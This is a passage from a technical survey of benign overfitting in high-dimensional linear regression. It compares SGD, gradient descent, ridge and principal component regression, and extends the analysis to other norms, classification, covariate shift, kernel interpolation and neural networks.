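The two rates also apply only at sample sizes too large to occur in practice. Summing the stepsizes in the theorem's version of SGD shows that it leaves a fraction of about exp(−n^0.1/(2 ln n)) of the first weight unlearned. At n = 1,000,000 that is 87%, compared with 20% for gradient descent. Without noise, SGD overtakes gradient descent only when n reaches roughly 10³⁰.

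SGD does beat gradient descent at ordinary sample sizes if the leading eigenvalue is further above 1/n and the stepsize stays constant. Suppose there are n = 1,000 Gaussian examples without label noise, one eigenvalue of 0.02, a million eigenvalues of 0.000001, and a signal of variance 1 in the first direction. Gradient descent recovers at most 0.02/0.021 = 95% of the weight, so its excess risk is at least about 0.0023. The last iterate of SGD with stepsize γ = 0.3 has an excess risk of about 0.00001. With label noise of variance σ² = 1 and both methods tuned, the excess risks are about 0.0034 for gradient descent and 0.0024 for SGD. The gap is smaller because noise then accounts for most of SGD's error.

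Later work makes the cost to gradient descent exact up to constants. Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression*, prove upper and lower bounds for gradient descent that match for every problem with a bounded signal-to-noise ratio, every small enough stepsize and every stopping time. Besides the exponentially shrinking error and the usual tail and variance terms, the bounds contain

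(A² + B²) ∑_{i≤k*} w*_i²/λ_i, with A = (1/n) ∑_{i>k*} λ_i and B² = (1/n) ∑_{i>k*} λ_i².

In the hard example A = 1/n, and A²w*_1²/λ_1 is n^(−0.2). More steps cannot remove this term.

### Spectra on which gradient descent wins

SGD owes its wins to a heavy tail, so a condition that excludes heavy tails should exclude the wins as well. Wu and colleagues require a constant c such that, for every threshold μ between 0 and λ_1,

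(1/μ) × (sum of the eigenvalues below μ) ≤ c × (number of eigenvalues above μ).

They describe such spectra as decaying fast and continuously. Power laws i^(−a) with a > 1 satisfy the condition with c = 1/(a − 1), and exponential spectra satisfy it too. The hard example and the spectrum 1/(i log^β i) with β > 1 do not satisfy it.

No benign sequence of spectra can satisfy the condition with a fixed c. If μ is just above the first eigenvalue after the interpolator's cut-off index k*, the left side is about the effective rank r_{k*}, which is at least bn, and k* eigenvalues lie above μ. The condition would then give bn ≤ ck*, but benign overfitting requires k*/n to go to zero.

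Under this condition, and with a bounded signal-to-noise ratio, some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess risk of at most a constant times that of SGD, for every SGD stepsize up to 1/(4 tr H). The theorem does not restrict where the signal lies. The bound holds with probability 1 − e^(−k*/c₀) for a constant c₀, where k* is now the cut-off index of gradient descent, so this guarantee is weak when gradient descent fits only a few directions.

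The proof compares two kinds of effective dimension. The variance error of gradient descent depends on D, with its sum of squared tail eigenvalues. The signal's error also depends on

D_1 = k* + ηt ∑_{i>k*} λ_i,

which uses the tail sum itself. Dividing the second part of D_1 by n gives the ratio of the tail's penalty, T/n, to the stopping penalty, 1/(ηt). When D_1 is much larger than D, the tail can shrink the signal noticeably even though it carries little noise into predictions. The condition on the spectrum keeps D_1 within a constant factor of D.

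### Optimal rates for power-law problems

For power laws, one can also compare each method with the best that any method could do. Wu and colleagues consider problems with σ² = 1, eigenvalues at most of order i^(−a) for some a > 1, and true weights for which ∑ λ_i^(1−2r) w*_i² is bounded. The exponent r ≥ 0 measures how strongly the signal favours the head. With r = 0 only the signal variance is bounded, and with r = 1/2 the length of w* is bounded. No method can guarantee an excess risk that falls faster than

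n^(−2ar/(1+2ar))

on every problem in the class. In the table, "optimal" means that a method reaches this rate, for SGD up to logarithms.

| Algorithm | r below (a−1)/(2a) | r from (a−1)/(2a) to 1 | r above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | does not vanish | does not vanish | does not vanish |
| Ridge regression | optimal | optimal | n^(−2a/(1+2a)) |
| One-pass SGD | n^(−2r) | optimal | optimal |
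| Gradient descent | optimal | optimal | optimal |

The interpolator's row follows from its variance error, which stays of order σ² when the eigenvalues equal i^(−a). The optimal rate comes from the earlier power-law model, whose signal exponent b corresponds to 1 + 2ar. In that model, the bias and variance errors balance at λ̃ = n^(−a/b).

SGD cannot make λ̃ smaller than order 1/n. If r is below (a − 1)/(2a), that is, if a > b, the balance point is below that limit, and the signal that SGD misses leaves an error of order n^(−2r).

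Ridge regression's bias error in the first direction is λ̃²w*_1²/λ_1 however quickly the remaining weights fall, so it cannot benefit from r above 1. This limit is called saturation. Gradient descent and SGD avoid it because their error in the leading directions shrinks exponentially, but SGD still saturates if it averages the iterates from its whole run.

With a = 2 and r = 0.1, the optimal rate is n^(−0.29) and the rate for SGD is n^(−0.2). Ignoring constants, reaching an excess risk of 0.01 takes about ten million examples with gradient descent or ridge regression and ten billion with SGD. Saturation makes a smaller difference. With a = 2 and r = 2, reaching the same excess risk takes about 180 examples with gradient descent and 320 with ridge regression.

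Gradient descent attains the optimal rate over the class, but SGD beats it on some problems in the class. The class only requires the eigenvalues to be *at most* of order i^(−a), so it contains spectra with one larger eigenvalue and a long flat tail. Wu and colleagues adapt their hard example by setting the tail eigenvalues to d^(−a), with d = n^(1.8/(2a−1)). For a = 1.2, the excess risk of SGD then falls like 1/n up to logarithms, while that of gradient descent falls no faster than n^(−0.71). If the eigenvalues must be of order exactly i^(−a), the condition from the previous subsection holds, and gradient descent is never worse than SGD by more than a constant factor. Much of the literature on SGD assumes only the upper bound, while much of the literature on ridge regression assumes the exact order, so their results can appear to conflict.

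### Answers to the open questions

Wu and colleagues left open how principal component regression compares with the other methods, a question that has since been answered. Principal component regression computes the eigenvectors of the sample covariance, discards those with eigenvalues below a threshold, and runs least squares on the rest. It therefore multiplies each sample direction by either 0 or 1, whereas gradient descent and ridge regression use factors that vary gradually between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues suspected that the abrupt cut-off might make the method worse at balancing bias and variance.

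Kim and colleagues compare principal component regression with every method that multiplies the least-squares solution along each eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix by a factor between 0 and 1 that never falls as the eigenvalue rises. This family includes the minimum-norm interpolator, ridge regression with λ ≥ 0 and gradient descent. They prove that for any problem with a bounded signal-to-noise ratio and large enough n, with probability at least 0.99, principal component regression with the best threshold has an excess risk of at most a constant times that of any method in the family. For both ridge regression and gradient descent, there are also problems on which principal component regression is better by a factor of order √n, even when the other method is perfectly tuned.

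In the example with one eigenvalue of 1 and 10,000 of 0.01, principal component regression with a threshold that keeps only the leading sample direction has an excess risk of about 0.0003, compared with 0.003 for gradient descent and 0.017 for ridge regression. Gradient descent does worse because it has to run long enough to learn the first weight, and in that time it picks up a little noise in each of the 10,000 others, which principal component regression discards. The result assumes the best threshold for each data set and leaves the constants unspecified, so it does not guarantee an improvement on a particular problem.

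One-pass SGD is outside the family because it does not act on the sample covariance in this way. The hard example for gradient descent is also hard for principal component regression, which recovers at most the same share λ_1/(λ_1 + 1/n) of the first weight. SGD can therefore beat every method in the family on some problems. Principal component regression can also beat SGD by a wide margin, since gradient descent can.

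Negative ridge penalties are also outside the family, because they multiply some directions by more than 1. Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent with stepsizes large enough to make the weights oscillate remains at least as good as ridge regression with λ < 0. The conjecture appears to be still open, although *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (Zhao, 2026) shows that early-stopped gradient descent on a negatively penalised objective can beat every stable negative ridge penalty by a polynomial factor.

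It remains open how best to reuse data. SGD that goes through the same examples in several epochs reduces to one-pass SGD with one epoch and approaches gradient descent with many epochs and a tiny stepsize. With good tuning it is therefore at least as good as either, up to constants. Wu and colleagues ask whether it can be better than both, and whether some other way of reusing data would improve on it. Drawing examples at random with replacement does not help, because that version is never better than gradient descent. The analysis of repeated epochs by Yan and colleagues leaves the question open, since its main theorem excludes the long tails that separate gradient descent from SGD.

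## Other data distributions and other norms

The comparison of algorithms assumed that test inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, and most of its proofs also assumed whitened inputs with independent, sub-Gaussian components. Bartlett and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that the independence assumption be relaxed and asking what happens with other losses and other interpolators. Later work has shown that interpolation with the minimum Euclidean norm works for a wide range of input distributions, but that minimising a different norm can give very different behaviour. Even the minimum Euclidean norm interpolator can fail if test inputs vary in directions where the training inputs barely varied.

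### Inputs without strong concentration

Shang replaces independent sub-Gaussian components with the condition that inputs rarely come close to zero. Very large inputs are not a problem in this argument, because the variance error becomes large when the smallest eigenvalue of the tail matrix A_k is small, and scaling up an input cannot make that eigenvalue smaller. The condition is only sufficient, and the result still requires sub-Gaussian label noise.

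Lecué and Shang (2022), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, obtain the same conditions and rate as in the Gaussian case under weak moment assumptions. Projections of the input need well-behaved moments only up to order log n, which is about 7 for a thousand examples, and the label noise needs slightly more than four moments. Log n is a natural threshold because controlling the moment of that order keeps the largest of n draws about as small as it would be for Gaussian data.

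Their proof also gives the effective rank r_k a geometric meaning. By the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem, a random projection of a high-dimensional convex body is nearly round if the projection's dimension is low enough. For the ellipsoid defined by the tail eigenvalues, that dimension can be up to about r_k. The n training examples act as a random projection to n dimensions, so the condition r_k ≥ bn makes the projected ellipsoid nearly round, and the tail then penalises every pattern of label noise about equally.

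For Gaussian data, Lecué and Shang also prove a lower bound on the average excess risk for each fixed signal, whereas Tsigler and Bartlett averaged over random signs. The lower bound matches the upper bound for every signal when the spectrum is split at k*.

### Norms other than the Euclidean

Gradient descent finds the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, but other training methods favour other norms. In some settings Adam, a popular optimiser for neural networks, selects the interpolator whose largest absolute weight is as small as possible. Both are ℓp norms, (∑ |w_i|^p)^(1/p), with p = 2 for the Euclidean norm and p = ∞ for the largest absolute weight. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute weights. For p ≠ 2 the interpolator generally has no closed formula, so the calculation with the trace does not carry over.

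Barzilai and Shamir prove results for every fixed p above 1. They assume that the input coordinates are independent, with mean zero and sub-Gaussian tails, and that the label noise is independent and sub-Gaussian too. The coordinates split into a head of k and a tail of m, each tail coordinate has the same variance ε, and the signal lies in the head. Let q be the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Ignoring logarithms, and with k much smaller than n, overfitting is benign if

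ε m^(2/q) k^max(2/p − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ m^min(2/q, 1),

where ≪ means that the ratio of the left side to the right side goes to zero. The upper limit on n ensures that the tail can absorb the noise, and the lower limit protects the signal. The table gives both limits for four norms.

| p | Tail size needed to absorb the noise | For n = 1,000, m well above | Limit that protects the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
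| ∞ | m ≫ n | 1,000 | ε m² ≪ n |
| 2 | m ≫ n | 1,000 | ε m ≪ n |
| 1.5 | m ≫ n^1.5 | 32,000 | ε m^(2/3) k^(1/3) ≪ n |
| 1.1 | m ≫ n^5.5 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | ε m^(2/11) k^(9/11) ≪ n |

For p = 2, these are the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues for a flat tail. For p = ∞, the norm depends only on the largest weight, so using many small weights at once does not increase it, and the tail can easily absorb the signal. The earlier spectrum with 100,000 tail eigenvalues of 0.00001 has ε m = 1, far below n = 1,000, but ε m² = 100,000, far above n.

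The proof fixes the head weights and asks how cheaply the tail can fit what remains. Let z be the list of n residuals that the head leaves in the training labels, and let X_t hold the tail columns of X. Convex duality gives the smallest possible norm of the tail weights as

max ⟨a, z⟩ over all a with ‖X_tᵀa‖_q ≤ 1,

where a has one entry for each training example. For Gaussian inputs, X_tᵀa has the same distribution as a single tail input multiplied by the Euclidean length of a. In high dimensions the ℓq norm of a tail input is nearly constant. Call it κ. The constraint on a then describes nearly a Euclidean ball of radius 1/κ, and the cost is about ‖z‖/κ. The head weights therefore solve something close to a least-squares problem, whichever p defines the norm. For p = 2, κ² is the tail sum T. Minimising ‖w_h‖² + ‖z‖²/T over the head weights w_h is ridge regression with penalty T/n, the implicit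 penalty from before.

When the inputs are not Gaussian, each entry of X_tᵀa is a weighted sum of n independent terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum is nearly Gaussian unless a few examples have most of the weight. Independent label noise spreads the residual over all the examples, and Barzilai and Shamir use this to show that the weight is also spread out for some nearly optimal a.

Their bound on the excess risk is a constant times

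√ε m^(1/q) k^max(1/p − 1/2, 0)/√n + (k/n)^(1/4) + √(n/m) + n/m^min(2/q, 1),

again without logarithms. With k = 10, n = 1,000 and m = 100,000, the second and third terms are 0.32 and 0.1, whereas the Euclidean theory has k/n = 0.01 and n/m = 0.01 in their place. The bound can therefore establish that overfitting is benign, but it greatly overstates the error at ordinary sample sizes. A more general theorem in the same paper drops the requirements of equal tail variances and a signal confined to the head. It covers any norm for which the set of allowed a is nearly round, but the coordinates must still be independent.

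### The ℓ1 norm

The required number of tail coordinates grows without limit as p approaches 1, and the theorem excludes p = 1. Minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolation, or basis pursuit, is still the natural choice for a signal with few nonzero weights, because it recovers such a signal exactly from enough examples without label noise.

Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, find its excess risk for Gaussian inputs with identity covariance. To leading order, it is

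σ²/log(d/n).

The formula holds if d is at least of order n log² n but not exponentially large, and the number of nonzero true weights is a small enough fraction of n. This result disproved a conjecture that the excess risk of basis pursuit never vanishes when the labels are noisy.

The rate is very slow. With n = 400 and d = 20,000, the excess risk is about 0.26σ². Halving it requires squaring d/n, from 50 to 2,500, which takes a million features. The Euclidean interpolator has a variance error of about 0.02σ² on the same data, but it loses 98% of the signal variance. For a signal variance of 1, the ℓ1 interpolator is better when σ² is below about 4. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a bias towards sparse solutions, which helps recover the signal, and sensitivity to noise.

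These results depend on Gaussian inputs much more than the results for the Euclidean norm do. Barzilai and Shamir consider inputs whose coordinates have independent random signs, with magnitude 1 for the first coordinate and some s below 1 for the others. If d exceeds 2n·2ⁿ, the excess risk of the ℓ1 interpolator is at least σ²(log n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, for a true weight vector of zero and some sub-Gaussian noise of variance σ². If the inputs are instead Gaussian with the same covariance, overfitting is benign.

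With so many coordinates, every pattern of n signs appears among the tail columns, and the smallest norm that the tail weights need to fit the residual z becomes the largest absolute entry of z divided by s. The first weight therefore minimises the largest absolute residual instead of the mean squared residual, so a single label with unusually large noise can determine it.

The counterexample requires a dimension exponential in n and specially chosen noise. Wang and colleagues simulated random-sign inputs at more ordinary sizes, with n = 400, and the error closely followed σ²/log(d/n). The Gaussian rate may therefore still hold for ±1 inputs with polynomially many features, but neither paper proves it.

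### Consistency from a norm bound

A more traditional argument would show that all models of a certain kind predict well, and then that the interpolator is one of them. Learning theorists call such a guarantee uniform convergence. The usual version, which needs a vanishing gap between training error and error on new data, fails for interpolators. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead bound the error on new data only for models with zero training error. For Gaussian inputs, every interpolator of length at most B, with B ≥ ‖w*‖, satisfies

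error on new data ≤ (1 + γ) B² tr(H)/n

with high probability, where the correction γ vanishes as n grows (it is not a stepsize here). The factor B² tr(H) bounds the square of a Gaussian width. To find the Gaussian width of a set, draw a random Gaussian direction, take the largest inner product, in absolute value, with any point of the set, and average over draws. Here the set is the ball of radius B after rescaling each direction by the standard deviation of the inputs. A sharper version replaces tr(H) by the tail sum T after any split at k, at the price of a term of order √(k/n) in γ.

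The argument also needs an upper limit on the length of the minimum-norm interpolator. The tail parts of the inputs have squared length about T and are nearly perpendicular, so fitting noise of variance σ² in n labels takes tail weights of length about σ√(n/T). If the tail's effective ranks are large, the whole interpolator therefore has length at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T). Using this as B gives

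error on new data ≤ (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))²,

up to factors that tend to 1. The right side tends to σ² if ‖w*‖²T/n goes to zero, so the excess risk vanishes.

For the earlier example with n = 1,000, T = 1, ten head weights of 1 and σ² = 1, the last formula gives 1.21, while the actual error is about 1.02. The theorem does not apply at this size, because its proof allows a constant as large as 66 in front of √(k/n), and with that value n would have to exceed 43,000 for ten head directions.

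Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalisation in some high-dimensional problems. Bartlett and Long proved in 2020 that no tight bound on the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator can depend only on the fitted model and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues reply that this result does not apply to their bound. It covers bounds that cannot use the training error, whereas theirs uses the fact that this error is zero. Their bound also limits the total error on new data, not the excess over an unknown σ².

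The reply is sound, and unlike a formula for a single interpolator, the approach shows that any interpolator only slightly longer than the minimum also predicts well. This matters if training stops a little short of the exact solution. The extra length must be small, because the worst interpolator at α times the minimum length would have an error of about α²σ². The argument still needs conditions on the spectrum, since the length bound requires a large R_k. Its rates are also somewhat slower than those of Bartlett and colleagues.

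The same method works for any norm if the typical size of an input is measured in the dual norm. Koehler and colleagues used it to give the first consistency result for basis pursuit with noisy labels and Gaussian inputs, though only when log d grows faster than n. They expected the Euclidean bound to extend beyond Gaussian inputs, but the example with ±1 inputs shows that their ℓ1 result does not in general.

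### Classification

If the labels are +1 and −1 and only the sign of the prediction matters, a model can shrink the signal heavily and still classify accurately, as long as the remaining signal is large compared with the random contribution of the tail.

Liu and Xia make this precise for Gaussian inputs and a signal along one eigenvector, with the minimum-norm interpolator fitted directly to the ±1 labels. Classification is benign if the ratio of contamination to surviving signal goes to zero, and the converse holds under regularity conditions. Benign regression also requires the surviving share of the signal to approach 1.

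Suppose n = 1,000 and the covariance has one eigenvalue of 1 and 100 million eigenvalues of 0.0001. The tail sum is 10,000, so the implicit penalty is 10, and the model keeps 1/11 of the first weight. If the label is the first coordinate itself, the excess risk is 83% of the signal variance. If the label is the sign of that coordinate, the fitted weight is about 0.073, and the tail adds a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.003 to each new prediction. The predicted sign is wrong for only about 1.3% of new inputs.

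Liu and Xia also construct two blocks of features for which interpolation fails on both classification and regression when the model uses either block alone. When the model uses both blocks, interpolation is benign for classification but still harmful for regression.

For classification, people more often use the logistic loss. If a linear rule can separate the training classes, gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, the rule that leaves the widest gap between them. Theory usually omits the intercept, a constant that the classifier adds to every score. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, puts it back. ("Bias term" here means the intercept and has nothing to do with bias error.)

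Kondo extends an analysis by Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, in which the input is ±μ, depending on the class, plus random noise that need not be sub-Gaussian. Adding an intercept appends a coordinate equal to 1 to every input, which raises every inner product between training inputs by 1. If the noise parts of the inputs have squared length about tr(H), where H is now the covariance of the noise, this moves the matrix of normalised inner products away from the identity by about n/tr(H). The inputs stay nearly perpendicular only if tr(H) is much larger than n.

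Kondo's sufficient condition is stronger than this. With four bounded moments and input lengths that don't vary wildly, it requires tr(H) to be at least of order n². If a fraction η of the training labels is wrong, the requirement grows by a factor 1/η. This factor is largest when few labels are wrong, although the paper's discussion takes it to mean that more label noise calls for more dimensions. Rare errors require a larger trace because the theorem is meant to show that the test error is close to η, and the permitted deviation shrinks with η.

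When all noise directions have variance 1, the theory without an intercept already requires d of order n³ under the same moment assumptions, so adding an intercept does not change this requirement. For other covariances the intercept may matter, but the conditions are only sufficient, so the extra requirement could be an artifact of the proof.

### When the test inputs change

Benign overfitting leaves large errors in the tail weights and relies on new inputs to vary little in those directions. Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the distribution of the inputs changes between training and use but the relation between input and label does not. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, analyse this for the Euclidean interpolator when the training and test covariances have the same eigenvectors. Each direction's share of the variance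 error is then multiplied by the ratio of its test variance to its training variance. If all head variances change by a factor ρ_h and all tail variances by ρ_t,

variance error ≈ σ²(ρ_h k/n + ρ_t n/R_k).

The table uses the same spectrum as before, with ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and 100,000 of 0.00001, and n = 1,000. It leaves the head unchanged and raises the test variance of every tail direction.

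| Test variance of each tail direction | Head part | Tail part | Variance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001, as in training | 0.01σ² | 0.01σ² | 0.02σ² |
| 0.0001 | 0.01σ² | 0.1σ² | 0.11σ² |
| 0.001 | 0.01σ² | 1σ² | 1.01σ² |

In the last row, each tail direction still has only a hundredth of the variance of a head direction, but the variance error is about fifty times larger than before. The fitted weights are the same in all three rows. Each of the 100,000 tail weights has an error of variance 0.01σ², the same as each head weight. Signal that the fit misses in the tail also adds more error. If 5% of a signal variance of 1 lies in the tail, its bias error rises from 0.05 to 5 in the last row.

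The variance error still vanishes if ρ_t grows more slowly than R_k/n, so spreading the same tail sum over more directions allows a larger shift in the tail. A longer tail does not help with a shift in the head, where ρ_h has to grow more slowly than n/k.

The shift can also improve predictions. Suppose the head variances double and the tail variances fall to a tenth of their original values. With 10,000 tail directions, the variance error falls from 0.11σ² to 0.03σ², but with a million tail directions it rises from 0.011σ² to about 0.02σ², because the tail contributed little before the shift. Mallinar and colleagues saw the same reversal in simulations.

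They also fitted interpolators to a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted images. Blurring, which removes variance from the tail, improved accuracy over the original test images. Adding pixel noise, which increases the tail variance, reduced accuracy. These images violate the assumptions of shared eigenvectors and a linear true model, so the mechanism appears to extend beyond the theorem.

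*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) allows any test covariance. The tail must be spread over many directions in training, but only its overall size matters at test time. In the example, a single tail direction with a test variance of 1 adds as much to the variance error as 100,000 directions with a test variance of 0.00001 each.

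A stronger ridge penalty cannot fully repair the damage. Tang and colleagues consider a training covariance with k eigenvalues of 1 and about √n eigenvalues of order 1/√n. The signal w* lies in the head, and the test inputs have variance 1 in every direction. If the penalty λ is well above 1/√n, the tail weights contribute a variance error of about σ²/(nλ²), and shrinking the head adds a bias error of about λ²‖w*‖². With σ² = ‖w*‖² = 1, the sum is smallest at λ = n^(−1/4), where it is 2/√n, or 0.02 for n = 10,000. Tang and colleagues prove that no positive penalty achieves a better rate than 1/√n.

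Principal component regression reaches the rate 1/n on the same problem because it sets the weights outside the leading sample directions to zero instead of shrinking them. This result requires that the signal lies in the head, that there is a clear gap between the head and tail eigenvalues, and that the method keeps the right number of directions. If part of the signal lies in the tail, principal component regression discards that part, and the shift increases the resulting error.

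## Kernels and neural networks

The interpolators behaved as the linear theory predicted on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, even though the images violated its assumptions. The theory needs predictions to be linear in the weights, but the inputs x can be nonlinear functions of raw measurements. Kernel regression has this form, and very wide neural networks have it approximately. However, most of the theorems also need the components of x to be close to independent, and nonlinear functions of the same few measurements are not.

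### Kernel regression and very wide networks

The minimum-norm interpolator's prediction at a new input x is xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which uses the inputs only through inner products. Kernel regression replaces each inner product with a kernel k(u, v), a function that measures how similar two raw inputs u and v are. The Laplace kernel, for example, is e^(−c‖u−v‖), where c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Every valid kernel is the inner product of feature vectors of u and v, which usually have infinitely many components. Interpolating with a kernel is therefore minimum-norm linear regression on those features, and the λ_i are the eigenvalues of their covariance. The number of weights, d, is often infinite even if the number of raw measurements, d_in, is small.

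A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, but if the network is very wide and starts from suitable random weights, gradient descent can fit the data while barely moving any single weight. The output then stays close to its first-order expansion around the initial weights. The features in this expansion are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and the inner product of the feature vectors at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In the infinite-width limit, and with minor modifications, training the network until it interpolates the data gives the same function as interpolating with the NTK.

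Bartlett and colleagues discussed the link between neural networks and benign overfitting in their original paper. The eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) can have a heavy tail, and a real network has a very large but finite number of weights, both of which favour benign overfitting. But they explained that their theorem does not apply, because the features are not a linear transformation of independent components. They also called the very wide regime "somewhat unrealistic" and left the extension to deep networks as an open problem.

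Independence fails, for example, when the raw input is a single angle θ, uniform on the circle. The features √2 cos θ and √2 cos 2θ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, but cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so the first determines the second.

### Interpolation with standard kernels

For common kernels and a fixed input dimension d_in, interpolating noisy labels is not benign, and a geometric argument shows this without requiring independent features. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) gave the first proof in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, for the Laplace kernel, odd d_in and label noise of ±1. They showed that the excess risk stays above a positive constant as n grows for any bandwidth c, even one chosen after seeing the data.

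The proof has two cases. If c is at most of order n^(1/d_in), the fitted function cannot change very quickly. It is wrong by exactly 1 at every training point, so it stays wrong by a constant amount in a small ball around most of them. The radius of each ball is proportional to the typical distance between neighbouring points, n^(−1/d_in), so its volume is of order 1/n, and together the balls fill a share of the input space that does not shrink as n grows. If c is larger, the fitted function falls back towards zero between the training points and loses part of the signal. In the terms of the linear theory, the first case fails because of variance and the second because of bias.

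Later papers widened the class of kernels. According to *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025), Buchholz (2022) extended the result to every fixed d_in and to kernels whose norm is a Sobolev norm of order s between d_in/2 and 3d_in/4. A Sobolev norm of order s measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order s. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) covers kernels that depend only on u − v, under conditions on their Fourier coefficients, and again allows a kernel width chosen from the data.

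*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) showed that overfitting can be harmful even without exact interpolation. With Gaussian label noise and kernels of the same smoothness, any function whose training error is below the noise level by a fixed fraction has an excess risk of at least a constant times σ², provided its norm is at most a constant multiple of the interpolator's. This includes ridge regression with too small a penalty and gradient descent that stops too late. The same holds for the NTK of fully connected networks of any fixed depth with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. So infinitely wide ReLU networks that fit part of the noise do not overfit benignly when d_in is fixed.

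Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, removed the kernel altogether. Their theorem concerns any interpolating function whose Sobolev norm is within a factor g of the smallest possible, and it allows norms built from p-th powers of the derivatives for any p ≥ 1, where no kernel formula exists. The excess risk is at least a constant times

g^(−p·d_in/(s·p − d_in)),

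for s between d_in/p and 1.5d_in/p. With d_in = 3, p = 2 and s = 2, the exponent is −6, so allowing twice the minimum norm lowers the guaranteed error by a factor of 64. The guarantee does not depend on n once n is large enough, so only interpolators whose norm grows much faster than the minimum can escape it.

### Kernels with narrow spikes

Haas and colleagues found interpolators that do escape it. They add a second, very narrow kernel with a small height ρ to an ordinary smooth one:

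k(u, v) = k_smooth(u, v) + ρ k_spike(u, v).

If the spike is narrower than the distance between any two training points, its matrix over the training set is almost exactly the identity. The full kernel matrix is then the smooth kernel's matrix plus ρI, which is the matrix used in ridge regression. Away from the training points, the spikes contribute almost nothing, so the model predicts almost what ridge regression with the smooth kernel would. At each training point, the spike adds the difference between the ridge prediction and the label, so the model fits every label. In linear regression, a long flat tail of eigenvalues likewise adds a multiple of the identity to XXᵀ.

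For a Laplace spike, consistency requires ρ to shrink to zero, though not too fast, and the spike's width to shrink slightly faster than n^(−2/d_in). With n = 10,000 points in two dimensions, a typical point is about 0.01 from its nearest neighbour, but the closest pair is only about 0.0001 apart, so the spikes must be narrower than that. With a good choice of ρ, the interpolator reaches the best possible rate for smooth target functions up to a factor of log² n.

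The kernel has to change with n for this to work, like the benign spectra that change with n in the linear theory. Haas and colleagues conclude that whether interpolation can be benign depends on smoothness, not dimension. High dimension still helps, because points are further apart and the spikes can be wider.

The spikes add little to the excess risk because they occupy so little volume, but they add more to a stricter measure of error. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* proves that, for bounded kernels, interpolation is always inconsistent in certain norms slightly stronger than the average squared error.

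Haas and colleagues also produce the spikes in a neural network by changing its activation function. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. An ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully. When they added a sine wave of amplitude 0.014 and frequency 100 to the ReLU, the network fitted all 15 labels and predicted almost optimally. Removing the sine wave after training, without changing the weights, left a smooth function close to the signal. This was a small demonstration, and Haas and colleagues do not know how to design such activations for more complex networks and data.

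### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The impossibility theorems give a lower bound on the error but do not show whether it levels off or grows. Mallinar and colleagues therefore classify learning methods by the limit of their test error as the sample size n grows and the task stays fixed. Overfitting is tempered if the excess risk converges to a positive constant, and catastrophic if the error in regression grows without limit. In classification with K equally common classes, catastrophic overfitting means that the error approaches 1 − 1/K, the same as random guessing.

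A kernel's eigenvalues suggest which case applies. When λ_i = i^(−α), the excess risk of the interpolator tends to (α − 1)σ², by the earlier calculation for power laws. The table applies this and related results to familiar kernels.

| Method | Eigenvalues | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression with a fixed ridge added to the kernel matrix | any with a finite sum | benign |
| Interpolation with the Laplace kernel or a ReLU NTK | about i^(−(d_in+1)/d_in) | tempered, excess risk about σ²/d_in |
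| Interpolation with the Gaussian kernel | about e^(−i^(2/d_in)) | catastrophic |

These predictions are less certain than the inconsistency theorems because the formula behind them treats the features as independent Gaussian variables. The resulting error can be calculated by hand in one case. With one input variable, the Laplace kernel's interpolator approaches straight lines between neighbouring training points. At a fraction u of the way from one point to the next, the noise in the prediction has variance ((1 − u)² + u²)σ², which averages to 2σ²/3 over the gap. The formula gives σ², so it correctly predicts tempered overfitting but overstates the excess risk by half.

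In higher dimensions, Mallinar and colleagues simulated the Laplace kernel on spheres and found that the excess risk fell like 1/d_in, though they could not tell whether the constant was 1 or smaller. They also found that the Gaussian kernel diverged on low-dimensional spheres but showed no sign of divergence on a 1,000-dimensional sphere with up to a million examples. A method that is catastrophic in the limit can therefore look tempered at any practical sample size.

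### Theorems about networks of finite width

The NTK results apply to networks whose features stay fixed during training. Ordinary networks change their features as they learn, and theorems about such networks cover only special cases.

Karhadkar and colleagues summarise several results on overfitting in neural networks. Kornowski and co-authors (2023) studied two-layer networks that learn a constant target when some training labels are flipped. Overfitting is benign if the input dimension d_in is at least of order n² log n, where n is the number of training examples, and tempered if d_in = 1. Ignoring constants, colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, which have 3,072 input values, would meet the first condition for only about 30 training examples. Joshi and co-authors (2023) studied two-layer networks with one input that interpolate noisy labels with the smallest possible weights. Overfitting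 by the same network is tempered under absolute error but catastrophic under squared error, because a few very large errors between training points dominate the average square.

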